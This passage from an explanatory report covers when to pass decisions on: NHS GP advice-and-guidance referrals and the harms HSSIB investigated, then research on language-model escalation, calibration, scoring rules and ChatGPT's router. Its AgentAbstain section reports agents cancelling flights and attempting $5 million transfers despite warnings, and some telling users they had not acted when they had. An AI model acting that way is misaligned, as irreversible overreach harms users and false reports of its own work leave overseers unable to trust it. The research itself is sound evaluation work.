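GPs made 327,152 requests in October 2025, 23% more than when the payment began and 26% more than in October 2024, according to Pulse's *GP advice and guidance requests up nearly a quarter since payment introduced*. Pulse reported in *GP A&G requests set to fall short of budget allocated for scheme* that they had made about 2.6 million requests by the end of December, of which 1.1 million counted as diversions. They made another 305,000 in February and 342,005 in March. If January was similar, the total for the year was roughly 3.5 million, well above the level two years earlier but short of 4 million. The health department told Pulse that it had funded "up to" 4 million requests and had never set a target.

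Part of the 23% rise from April to October came from October having 23 working days and April only 20. Per working day, the rise was nearer 7%. Comparing October 2025 with the previous October avoids this problem. Requests rose 26% over that year, but they had been growing almost as fast before the fee. If Pulse's percentage is right, they rose from 142,883 in April 2022 to about 266,000 in April 2025, when the fee began, an average of 23% a year.

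Growth in diversions sped up a little. Rolewicz and colleagues report that diversions rose by 18% between April–November 2024 and the same months of 2025, after rising by 13% the year before. If growth had stayed at 13%, there would have been about 46,000 fewer diversions in April–November 2025. Rolewicz and colleagues estimate that the payments had cost £43.5 million by then. Even if the fee caused the whole difference, the NHS paid more than £900 for each additional diversion. The researchers see no sign that the policy made requests grow faster than they would have anyway.

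NHS England offered the fee to every practice at once and nearly all signed up, so there is no group of unpaid practices to compare them with. The caps could have provided a better test, because a practice that had reached its cap earned nothing for further requests. If the £20 mattered, requests from those practices should have fallen relative to requests from practices still below their caps.

The rise has other explanations. Paul Evans, who chairs the committee representing GPs in Gateshead and South Tyneside, told Pulse that some departments at Newcastle's hospitals had decided that everything must go through advice and guidance. Practices that complied were asking for advice about patients they would previously have referred. Evans also said that £20 was "absolutely not enough" to cover the tasks specialists set before they would accept a referral. Some of the increase may also come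 from better records, since a GP who once phoned a colleague informally could now gain £20 by logging the call.

### What counts as a diversion

A request counts as diverted when the specialist returns it with advice and the NHS expects the advice to have prevented a referral. Nobody has to check later whether it did. For example, a dermatologist might advise a GP to try a cream for a patient's rash. If the cream fails and the GP refers the patient six weeks later, the patient joins the waiting list but the request still counts as diverted. A government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* describes the outcome as treatment that is not a hospital referral "at that time" and says the GP can still refer the patient at any point.

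The measure can also include patients whom the GP never intended to refer. A GP who only wants help with a blood result may get a useful answer, and the NHS may record a diversion even though no referral was planned. Sellers of customer-service AI and their clients similarly disagree about when a conversation counts as "resolved".

The health minister Stephen Kinnock nevertheless told Parliament that advice and guidance had "avoided 1.1 million patients being added to waiting lists" between April and November 2025 (Kinnock (2026), in *General Practitioners*). The 1.1 million is a count of diverted requests, and one patient can be the subject of several.

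Referrals kept rising. Rolewicz and colleagues found 3% more, or roughly 400,000, in April–November 2025 than a year earlier. Diversions rose by about 170,000 over the same period. Even if every additional diversion had prevented a referral, referrals would have risen by only about 4% without them. The increase doesn't prove that advice was useless, since more patients may have needed care, but the diversions were too few to shorten the queue.

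GPs have made the least use of advice in the specialties with the longest waits. Orthopaedics and ear, nose and throat account for a fifth of the waiting list, but GPs ask for relatively little advice in either. They ask much more often in cardiology and dermatology, which account for 11%. Rolewicz and colleagues suggest that advice may suit some specialties less well. They also describe a hospital neurology service where specialists' advice informed more patients' treatment but the number of outpatient appointments did not fall.

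### From a fee to an expectation

The fee ended after a year, in April 2026, when the government moved the money, now £82 million, into practices' core funding. As under capitation, a practice now gets the same sum however many requests for advice it makes, which by itself should make GPs ask less often.

The new contract, by contrast, requires practices to use advice and guidance before or instead of a planned referral "where clinically appropriate", and to follow local referral pathways. Official publications do not define "clinically appropriate". Kinnock says that the contract does not make advice compulsory in all circumstances and that GPs keep their right to refer.

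A dispute about targets made GPs suspicious of these assurances. NHS England's guidance had said that the next stage of the policy would help divert at least 25% of referrals by March 2027, as Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE rows back on controversial target* reported. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, threatened collective action. NHS England then wrote to GPs to say that there was no national target for diverting a fixed share of referrals, according to Pulse's *NHS England backtracks on target for one in four GP referrals*. Kinnock said the 25% figure was based on areas where the model was already working well.

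Figures since April 2026 are incomplete. Shelford Group's *Outpatient Transformation* reports that ten large hospital trusts received 117,482 requests in August, about 38,000 of them pre-referral. One month of data from ten trusts can't show whether GPs ask more or less often now that they aren't paid for it, and any change could be due to the contract as easily as to the lost fee.

The specialists who answered got no fee per request either. In a Royal College of Physicians survey in February 2025, 80% of the senior doctors who responded gave advice and guidance, but half said their job plans allowed no time for it. A clear request takes about ten minutes to answer. At that rate, March 2026's requests needed about 57,000 hours of specialists' time. The college warns that patients who need an appointment may wait longer as a result, because the same doctors run the clinics. In the threshold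 formula, questions that are easy to ask can increase the burden of every referral by lengthening the specialist's queue.

### A second gatekeeper

NHS England also asked hospitals to set up "single points of access", starting with ten specialties by October 2026. All requests for advice and all planned referrals in a specialty, except urgent referrals for suspected cancer, go to one digital entry point. A team led by a consultant, the most senior grade of hospital doctor, reviews each one. The team can offer an appointment, ask for more information, redirect the patient to another service or send the GP advice.

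This adds a second gatekeeper after the GP. Even when the GP is sure that a patient needs to be seen, the reviewer also applies a threshold, and a hospital with a long waiting list has a reason to make it stricter. The reviewer knows more about the disease, but the GP has examined the patient and may have known her for years, so a second opinion improves the decision only if the letter includes enough of what the GP knows.

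NHS England says that a GP who remains concerned after receiving advice should have a route to refer, and the BMA wants GPs to use it. The BMA's *GPCE updated guidance on Advice and Guidance (A&G)* (2026) accepts advice as a useful clinical tool but opposes using it to deflect referrals or pass unfunded work to general practice. It tells GPs who want an appointment for a patient to say so clearly in the referral, and to reply formally if the hospital sends advice instead. In August the BMA cited a survey in which GPs said that a quarter of their referrals were coming back as advice.

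### What the safety investigators found

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, published an interim report, *Electronic patient record systems*, in August 2026. In it, clinicians said that most requests for advice had helped patients. GPs valued quick replies that answered their question and explained what to do if the patient did not improve. Most first replies came within two working days, but about 15% took longer than ten days.

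The report also describes patients who came to harm. One man with epilepsy had repeated seizures, and his GP asked neurologists for advice. After a month without a reply, the GP sent an urgent referral, but the hospital did not respond for more than six weeks. The man had a seizure at home and died after a cardiac arrest. The coroner mentioned the delayed responses among several factors in the man's care.

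Another GP suspected skin cancer and referred a patient several times through a pathway that made advice compulsory. Each time, a specialist replied with advice based on a photograph. More than six months passed before a specialist saw the patient and diagnosed melanoma, which was by then more advanced. If the hospital recorded each reply as a diversion, this patient accounted for several diversions.

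In a third case, a urology department turned a GP's question about blood in a patient's urine into a referral, which the hospital then cancelled by mistake without telling the GP or the patient. Six months later, doctors found endometrial cancer, and the patient needed major surgery.

Only the melanoma case was mainly a misjudgement about who needed a specialist. In the other two, the gatekeeper passed the case on, but the hospital delayed or lost it. The cost of asking in the worked example doesn't include the risk of either. A GP who has sent a question may also feel that she has acted, and wait for a reply when she would otherwise have referred the patient immediately.

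HSSIB could not determine how common such harm is. GPs made more than 8.5 million pre-referral requests between 2023 and 2025. A search of two national incident databases for the same years found 28 reports in which advice and guidance may have contributed to actual or potential harm, and many of these recorded no harm. But the search missed reports that didn't use its search terms, and GPs often had trouble reporting incidents. Clinicians described far more cases than the databases contained. HSSIB also did not compare these patients with similar patients whose GPs referred them directly, some of whom come to harm on the waiting list.

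The report is stronger evidence about how hospitals ran the service. Investigators found that some local pathways required GPs to ask for advice before referring, and that some specialists declined to see patients even when the GP remained concerned. Some pathways used advice for suspected cancer, although under national guidance it should not replace an urgent cancer referral. Requests ranged from a single typed question to a patient's entire record, and some specialists had to reply without access to the full history. The local boards that were supposed to monitor the service were losing staff in a reorganisation. In 2025/26 they were meant to audit wherever the diversion rate exceeded 45%, but investigators saw no board doing so during their visits. NHS England later gave the investigators one example of monitoring.

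HSSIB recommended standard templates for requests and replies, and a rapid evaluation before the NHS expanded the service further. NHS England is commissioning an external evaluation. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, said that fewer referrals would not be a success if they led to delays or put patients at risk (Healthcare Today, *Reevaluation of NHS advice and guidance services needed*, 2026). The BMA called the findings a "tragic vindication" of GPs' concerns. Rolewicz and colleagues had pointed out in February that nobody had evaluated the policy systematically, and doubted that it would be a "silver bullet" for waiting lists.

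In October HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) reported another fault in the electronic referral system, which many hospitals use to track requests and referrals. If nobody acts on a referral for 180 days, the system removes it from the hospital's worklist without warning, even if the patient has no appointment. The deadline for single points of access had passed three weeks earlier. The NHS's first practical guide to setting one up, which covers gastroenterology, came out on 20 November, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Elective Single Point of Access clinical toolkit* (2026).

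## Language models tested and trained on when to pass a decision on

Researchers can measure a language model's threshold more directly than a doctor's. They can give the model thousands of cases, state how likely its answer is to be right in each, and record when it escalates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this in April 2026 with eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Meta's Llama and the models of the French company Mistral.

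### A prediction, then a choice

The cases came from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the record, so predicting that a lender would reject a bad loan would have counted as wrong if the lender had approved it.

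Each test had two steps. In the first, the model received a case with a hint about accuracy and made a prediction. For example, the hint could be that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second step, the model received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

A model that escalates often may have a high threshold or low confidence in its own answers, and the hint helps separate the two. If the hint puts accuracy at 91% for every model, differences in how often they escalate should come mainly from their thresholds. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to escalation rate against accuracy and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

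| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. (The paper's introduction describes models that prefer to escalate as having a lower threshold, but its formula and results give them a higher one.)

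When the hint gave an accuracy of 80%, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. Model size did not explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily. If a company replaced its front-line model with another from the same maker, its staff could therefore receive far more or far fewer cases, even if the model's instructions stayed the same.

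Any of these thresholds could be right, because the researchers had not yet told the models how bad an error or an escalation would be. A threshold of 56% is right if an error is a little over twice as bad as an escalation, and 91% is right if it is about 11 times as bad.

The straight lines are also a rough summary. Every model escalated less overall as accuracy rose, but for several the rate did not fall steadily. The subject can also affect how often models escalate. In a fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of cases, and the hints made little difference.

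### How accurate the models took themselves to be

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. Suppose a model escalates 30% of cases when the hint puts its accuracy at 90%. If it also escalates 30% of cases without a hint, it is behaving as if it were 90% sure. By this measure, the models' average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while their accuracy was between 75% and 80%. They were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

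GPT-5-mini's average confidence (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%), but the gap was much larger on some types of case. The model underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment, so no single correction would fix both errors.

A model's confidence did not predict its threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident on average but escalated most cases. GPT-5-mini was underconfident on most types of case but usually acted without escalating.

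The confidence figures are less certain than the thresholds because the researchers inferred confidence from behaviour. A model might escalate more without a hint simply because the prompt contains less information. If a model's escalation rate barely changes with accuracy, a small change in the rate also implies a large change in the confidence estimate.

### Telling a model what errors cost

Next, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75% accuracy. They also varied whether the model reasoned at length before it chose. The table shows how often each model made the right choice, which was to escalate if the accuracy given in the hint was below 75% and act if it was higher.

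| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is not a fair test of the models, since they weren't told the costs. But stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it also reasoned. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. The paper calls the combination of stated costs and reasoning near-optimal, which is generous, because even GPT-5-mini got about one choice in eight wrong when given the accuracy figure.

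Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, meaning they trained it further, on worked answers that did the calculation step by step. With the loan hint above, the error rate is 9%. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the expected harm from acting is 4 × 0.09, or 0.36 of an escalation, so the model should act. If an error is 20 times as bad, the expected harm is 1.8 escalations, so it should escalate. After training on hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, the model made the right choice 100% of the time on all three and on the films, which it had not seen in training. Its lowest score under any wording of how bad errors and escalations were was 98.3%.

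Without the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually one between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates the model's skill, because some of the choices were easy. The test used six cost ratios, from 2 to 50, so the right threshold ranged from 50% to 98%. A model with a fixed estimate of 80% for its own accuracy would act when the ratio is 2 and escalate when it is 50, and both choices would usually be right. When the ratio was 4, the right choice depended on whether accuracy was above 75%, and the trained model got only 48% to 68% of these choices right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

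The model had therefore learned to apply a threshold but not to estimate its own chance of being right. In real use it needs both, because a phone company's customers don't attach an accuracy figure to their questions. NICE's 3% rule has the same limitation, since a GP who follows it still has to work out each patient's risk. A company could supply the figure by measuring how often the model has been right on each kind of question. This should work well for roaming charges, where there are thousands of past cases, but badly for unusual questions, which are often the ones that most need a human.

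### Newer models that should have stopped

Later tests cover stronger models than these eight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models worked as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks such as cancelling a flight or sending money.

The test has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent can complete one version, but the other has a single change that should make it refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a file might be labelled as the approved 2024 draft while the official register lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the first version and stops on the second. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

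The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. An agent that could do a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the version where it should have stopped. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than earlier ones, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

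Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.4%. It stopped on 79.0% of the tasks where it should have and failed 23.5% of the tasks it should have carried out, compared with 65.4% and 9.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each failed task counts as a needless escalation, the formulas used earlier for English GPs give discrimination scores (*d′*) of about 1.5 for Claude and 1.7 for Gemini, and scores for reluctance to pass a case on (*c*) of about 0 and 0.5. Gemini was therefore only a little better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but much less ready to stop. The comparison is rough because an agent can also fail a task by making a mistake.

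Agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, passing 28%. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (October 2026) found a similar weakness. It tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 simulated healthcare episodes. The models were accurate when the records were complete and consistent, but they often failed to escalate when something was wrong. They handled out-of-date summaries far better than contradictions, and prompt instructions about uncertainty sometimes made their performance worse.

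A more harmful error should raise the threshold for acting, so agents should stop more readily before doing something they can't undo. Liu and colleagues found no sign that they do. Agents stopped correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

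Where the warning appeared during the task, 74% of these agents' failures came after a tool had already returned the warning to them. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user that it had not. This is worse than an ordinary missed escalation, because the user has no reason to check.

The study ran each task only once per model. AI systems wrote the tasks and helped judge the answers, although three human reviewers each rated at least 94% of a sample of the tasks as well designed. The study also counted a flat refusal as a success, even though a refusal doesn't get the case to anyone who can deal with it.

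A company can make some of these decisions itself. *READY or Not* (2026) distinguishes between a model's judgment that a case is undecidable and the company's decision to send a finished result to a human reviewer. The company can then choose the cheapest review policy that meets its reliability target, regardless of the model's threshold.

### Handing over partway through

In most AI services, the decision to escalate comes before the model starts work or after it has finished. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand over to a larger one while it is still writing its answer. At each step, the system updates *B*, its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. The simplest rule is to hand over when

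*B* < *q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*

Here *q* is the larger model's chance of being right, *L* is the cost of an error and *γ* is the cost of handing over. The answer takes *T* steps, of which the small model has completed *t*, and each step costs *κ*. The last term is the cost of finishing the answer, divided by *L*. This is the basic threshold from earlier, with *γ* as the specialist's cost and the remaining steps as the gatekeeper's effort. Completed steps don't count because the company has already paid for them.

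Shaikh's simulation sets penalties of 1 for an error, 0.15 for handing a question to the larger model, and 0.002 for each of the 40 steps. The larger model is right 90% of the time. The threshold falls from 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. The small model is right only 60% of the time, so it starts well below the threshold, and the rule hands over 62% of questions after a single step.

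This rule hands over too soon because it compares handing over now only with finishing the answer. The small model can also take one more step and then decide again. A step takes little compute and may show whether the answer is going well, much as a GP's "test of time" can show whether an illness is serious. To find the best rule, Shaikh starts at the last step, where there is nothing left to wait for, and works backwards. In the simulation, the best threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, when it jumps to 0.75. The small model should therefore stop early only if its answer is almost certainly failing.

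The best rule got 96.0% of answers right, with an average penalty of 0.111 for computing and handovers. The hasty rule got 93.4% right, with a higher average penalty of 0.129. Waiting is better only because each step adds so little to the penalty. If a step added ten times as much, the best rule would hand over nearly everything at the start.

All this depends on how accurate *B* is. Shaikh proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, errors in *B* raise the expected cost by no more than their average size multiplied by *L*. If an error costs the phone company $200 and *B* is wrong by five percentage points on average, the extra cost is at most $10 per question. The worst errors in *B* come from wrong answers that look confident. When Shaikh made 30% of the small model's failing answers look like successful ones, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over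 also fell, from 47% to 37%, which a company might mistake for an improvement.

Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks with two Qwen coding models, one nearly five times the size of the other. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. The system estimated *B* from the probabilities the smaller model gave to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). At the start of an answer, *B* was little better than chance at separating successes from failures. By the end, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time.

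With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together, the two models solved 74.7% of the tasks. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over gave about the same accuracy but used 43% more tokens. The saving in computing would be smaller than the saving in tokens, because the comparison counts all tokens equally and a token from the large model takes several times as much computing.

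The large model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong, so even perfect escalation would have solved only 83.3% of all the tasks. In the simulation, by contrast, the larger model was equally reliable on easy and hard questions, which exaggerates the benefit of passing on the hard ones.

The test used old, small models and a fixed threshold, so it does not show how well the best rule works in practice. The large model attempted each task without seeing the small model's unfinished work, so the results don't show whether that work would have helped it, as a good referral letter helps a specialist. Many commercial AI services provide token probabilities only after an answer is complete, or not at all, so companies that use those services could not apply this method.

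### Why scoring rules reward guessing

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a language model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scoring rule can therefore shift the model's threshold for passing a decision on, much as a fee shifts a GP's threshold for referring a patient.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring rules for language models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong.

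To discourage guessing, a test can deduct *k* points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

If the penalty *k* is *t*/(1 − *t*), the expected score from answering is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model therefore does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 for 90%.

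| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The table shows the average score for answering. Abstaining always scores zero, so the model should answer only when that average is positive. The phone company would need a penalty of about 16 points to give its help chat the best threshold, 94.1%.

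Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state the threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. If the penalty for errors is hidden, the best model depends on its size, since a high penalty favours cautious models and a low one favours bold models, and developers will not agree on which penalty is right. If it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold, as long as it adjusts to each. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies too much between uses for a general test to capture. They also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since a model can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question.

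A penalty does not stop an overconfident model from answering too often. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the problem either, because a test that marks answers only as right or wrong still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Training models to report their confidence

Developers can also change the reward itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that right-or-wrong rewards often worsen a model's calibration and make it give more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. In their method, the model gives an answer and states its confidence, *p*, and the reward is

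*y* − (*p* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.36. If it states 95%, the average falls to about 0.24. The reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's real chance of being right, and it still favours correct answers over wrong ones. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

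*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward in a different way. It starts by rewarding a model for abstaining when its confidence is below a threshold *t*. Training with a different threshold for each question proved unstable, so the method averages the reward over all thresholds instead.

A calculation shows why the result is the same. Multiplying the points in the earlier penalty rule by 1 − *t* gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. A model with stated confidence *p* answers at every threshold below *p*. Its points over all thresholds from 0 to 1 add up to *p* − *p*²/2 if the answer is right and −*p*²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − *p*)² and −*p*², the same values as the reward above.

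A company can then set the threshold after training. The same model can send fraud reports to staff unless it is 98% sure and answer questions about opening hours when it is 60% sure. If staff time becomes more expensive, the company can lower a threshold without retraining the model. Shaikh therefore recommends keeping the estimate of success separate from the costs.

This kind of training needs questions with checkable answers. A model that learns to judge its confidence on mathematics problems may still misjudge it in a billing dispute, where the right answer is harder to establish.

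### How often the newest models guess

The latest models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The rest are questions that it answers only partly or declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software.

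OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not get right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model tested. Because the rate excludes questions a model got right, a model that gets 60% right and guesses on 59% of the rest answers about 24% of all questions wrongly. With a guessing rate of 4%, it would answer fewer than 2% wrongly.

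Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1 point, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. Readers can use the published figures to work out how two leading models would rank under other penalties.

| | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
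|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 58.6 | 54 | 17 |

Claude answers more questions correctly and scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty. Gemini scores higher when the penalty is 1, and far higher when it is 9. A company that chose its front-line model by accuracy alone would pick Claude, even for work in which a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good.

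The guessing rate measures a model's willingness to answer more than its ability to tell which questions it should decline. A model could reduce its rate to zero by declining every question, much as a GP could avoid missed referrals by referring every patient. Zero is also not the right target when errors do little harm.

Guessing can fall quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that guessing has increased.

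Developers now have some reason to reduce guessing. The knowledge test is one of nine in Artificial Analysis' main ranking, which Gemini 4 Carbon led in late October, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. But the questions test recall of facts, and a model that declines to answer doesn't have to choose who should take over or explain the case to them.

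## ChatGPT's router: passing questions to a stronger model under a flat subscription

A service that combines a cheap model with a stronger one can choose between them in two main ways. In a *cascade*, the cheap model answers every question first. A separate program scores the answer, and if the score is below a threshold, the service calls the stronger model. The cheap model and the scoring program together are the gatekeeper. A *router* picks a model before either has answered, using only the question.

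### What cascades and routers save

In *FrugalGPT* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou built an early cascade from commercial models, whose prices could differ a hundredfold. They trained a small language model to score answers, and an optimiser chose the order of the models and the threshold at each step. They reported matching the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, but on one of their tests the cascade matched GPT-4 at a fifth of its cost, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026).

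*RouteLLM* (2024) describes a router trained to predict the chance that the stronger of two models would give the better answer. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the training data included 120,000 synthetic examples and 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and pick the better one.

Suppose a service receives 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones. An answer costs $0.002 from its small model and $0.02 from its large one. The small model correctly answers 95% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, compared with 97% and 80% for the large model. A router sends 60% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones to the large model. A cascade escalates 85% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones.

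| | Total cost | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $2.00 | 755 |
| Large model only | $20.00 | 919 |
| Router | $7.76 | 848 |
| Cascade | $8.50 | 884 |

The router cuts the cost by 61% compared with using only the large model, but it makes 71 more errors. The saving is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about 17 cents, or about 33 cents for the cascade. The phone company in the earlier example loses $200 on each error, so it should use neither.

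The cascade is more accurate here because the example assumes it has better discrimination, which is plausible since it can check the small model's answer. But whenever it escalates, users wait for two answers and the service pays for both. With these prices, a cascade saves money only if it escalates fewer than 90% of questions. If the large model cost twice as much as the small one, the limit would be 50%. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) likewise notes that cascades save little when the small model often fails.

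Recent tests have been less encouraging than the early ones. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on the same models and questions. Several recent methods, including the commercial service OpenRouter, were no more accurate than the best single model and did not reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The routers seemed to learn broad differences, such as which model is best at mathematics, but often failed to pick the right model for an unusual question. On questions that at most three of 20 small models could answer, two of the leading routers picked one of those models less than 25% of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

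Better routers could save much more. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router would match the best single model's quality at 85% lower cost. A perfect router that ignored cost would make 54% fewer errors than that model, and a perfect judge that compared the models' answers before choosing one would make 66% fewer.

### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Before that, users picked from a list of models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess".

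According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose a model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. The first two signals mostly reflect errors that users notice, since someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch models. When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the two models took over.

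Many users disliked the change. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that they felt they had lost control, and that some thought OpenAI was trying to deceive them. Some suspected that the router was steering expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI had also sharply reduced paying customers' quota of reasoning requests. Some of the anger was about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, an older model that some users treated as a friend. OpenAI said it had fixed "buggy" routing, so a technical fault may explain some of the poor answers.

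OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that users gained a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" on 12 August. Plus subscribers could now send 3,000 messages a week to the reasoning model, and paying users got GPT-4o back. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman also promised that ChatGPT would show which model was answering.

OpenAI had also been using the router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October it said that an updated fast model now handled these conversations just as well, and began sending them to that model instead. A gatekeeper doesn't need to escalate the kinds of cases it can handle as well as a specialist.

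On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users then got the fast model unless they selected "Thinking". Other subscribers kept automatic routing.

### How ChatGPT escalates questions now

OpenAI retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, except for safety. The table shows the position in early December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

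| Plan | How a question gets more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | The user selects "Think", which uses the same cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Plus and Pro | The user chooses a thinking level |
| Business | The user chooses a level, but ChatGPT can also add reasoning automatically |
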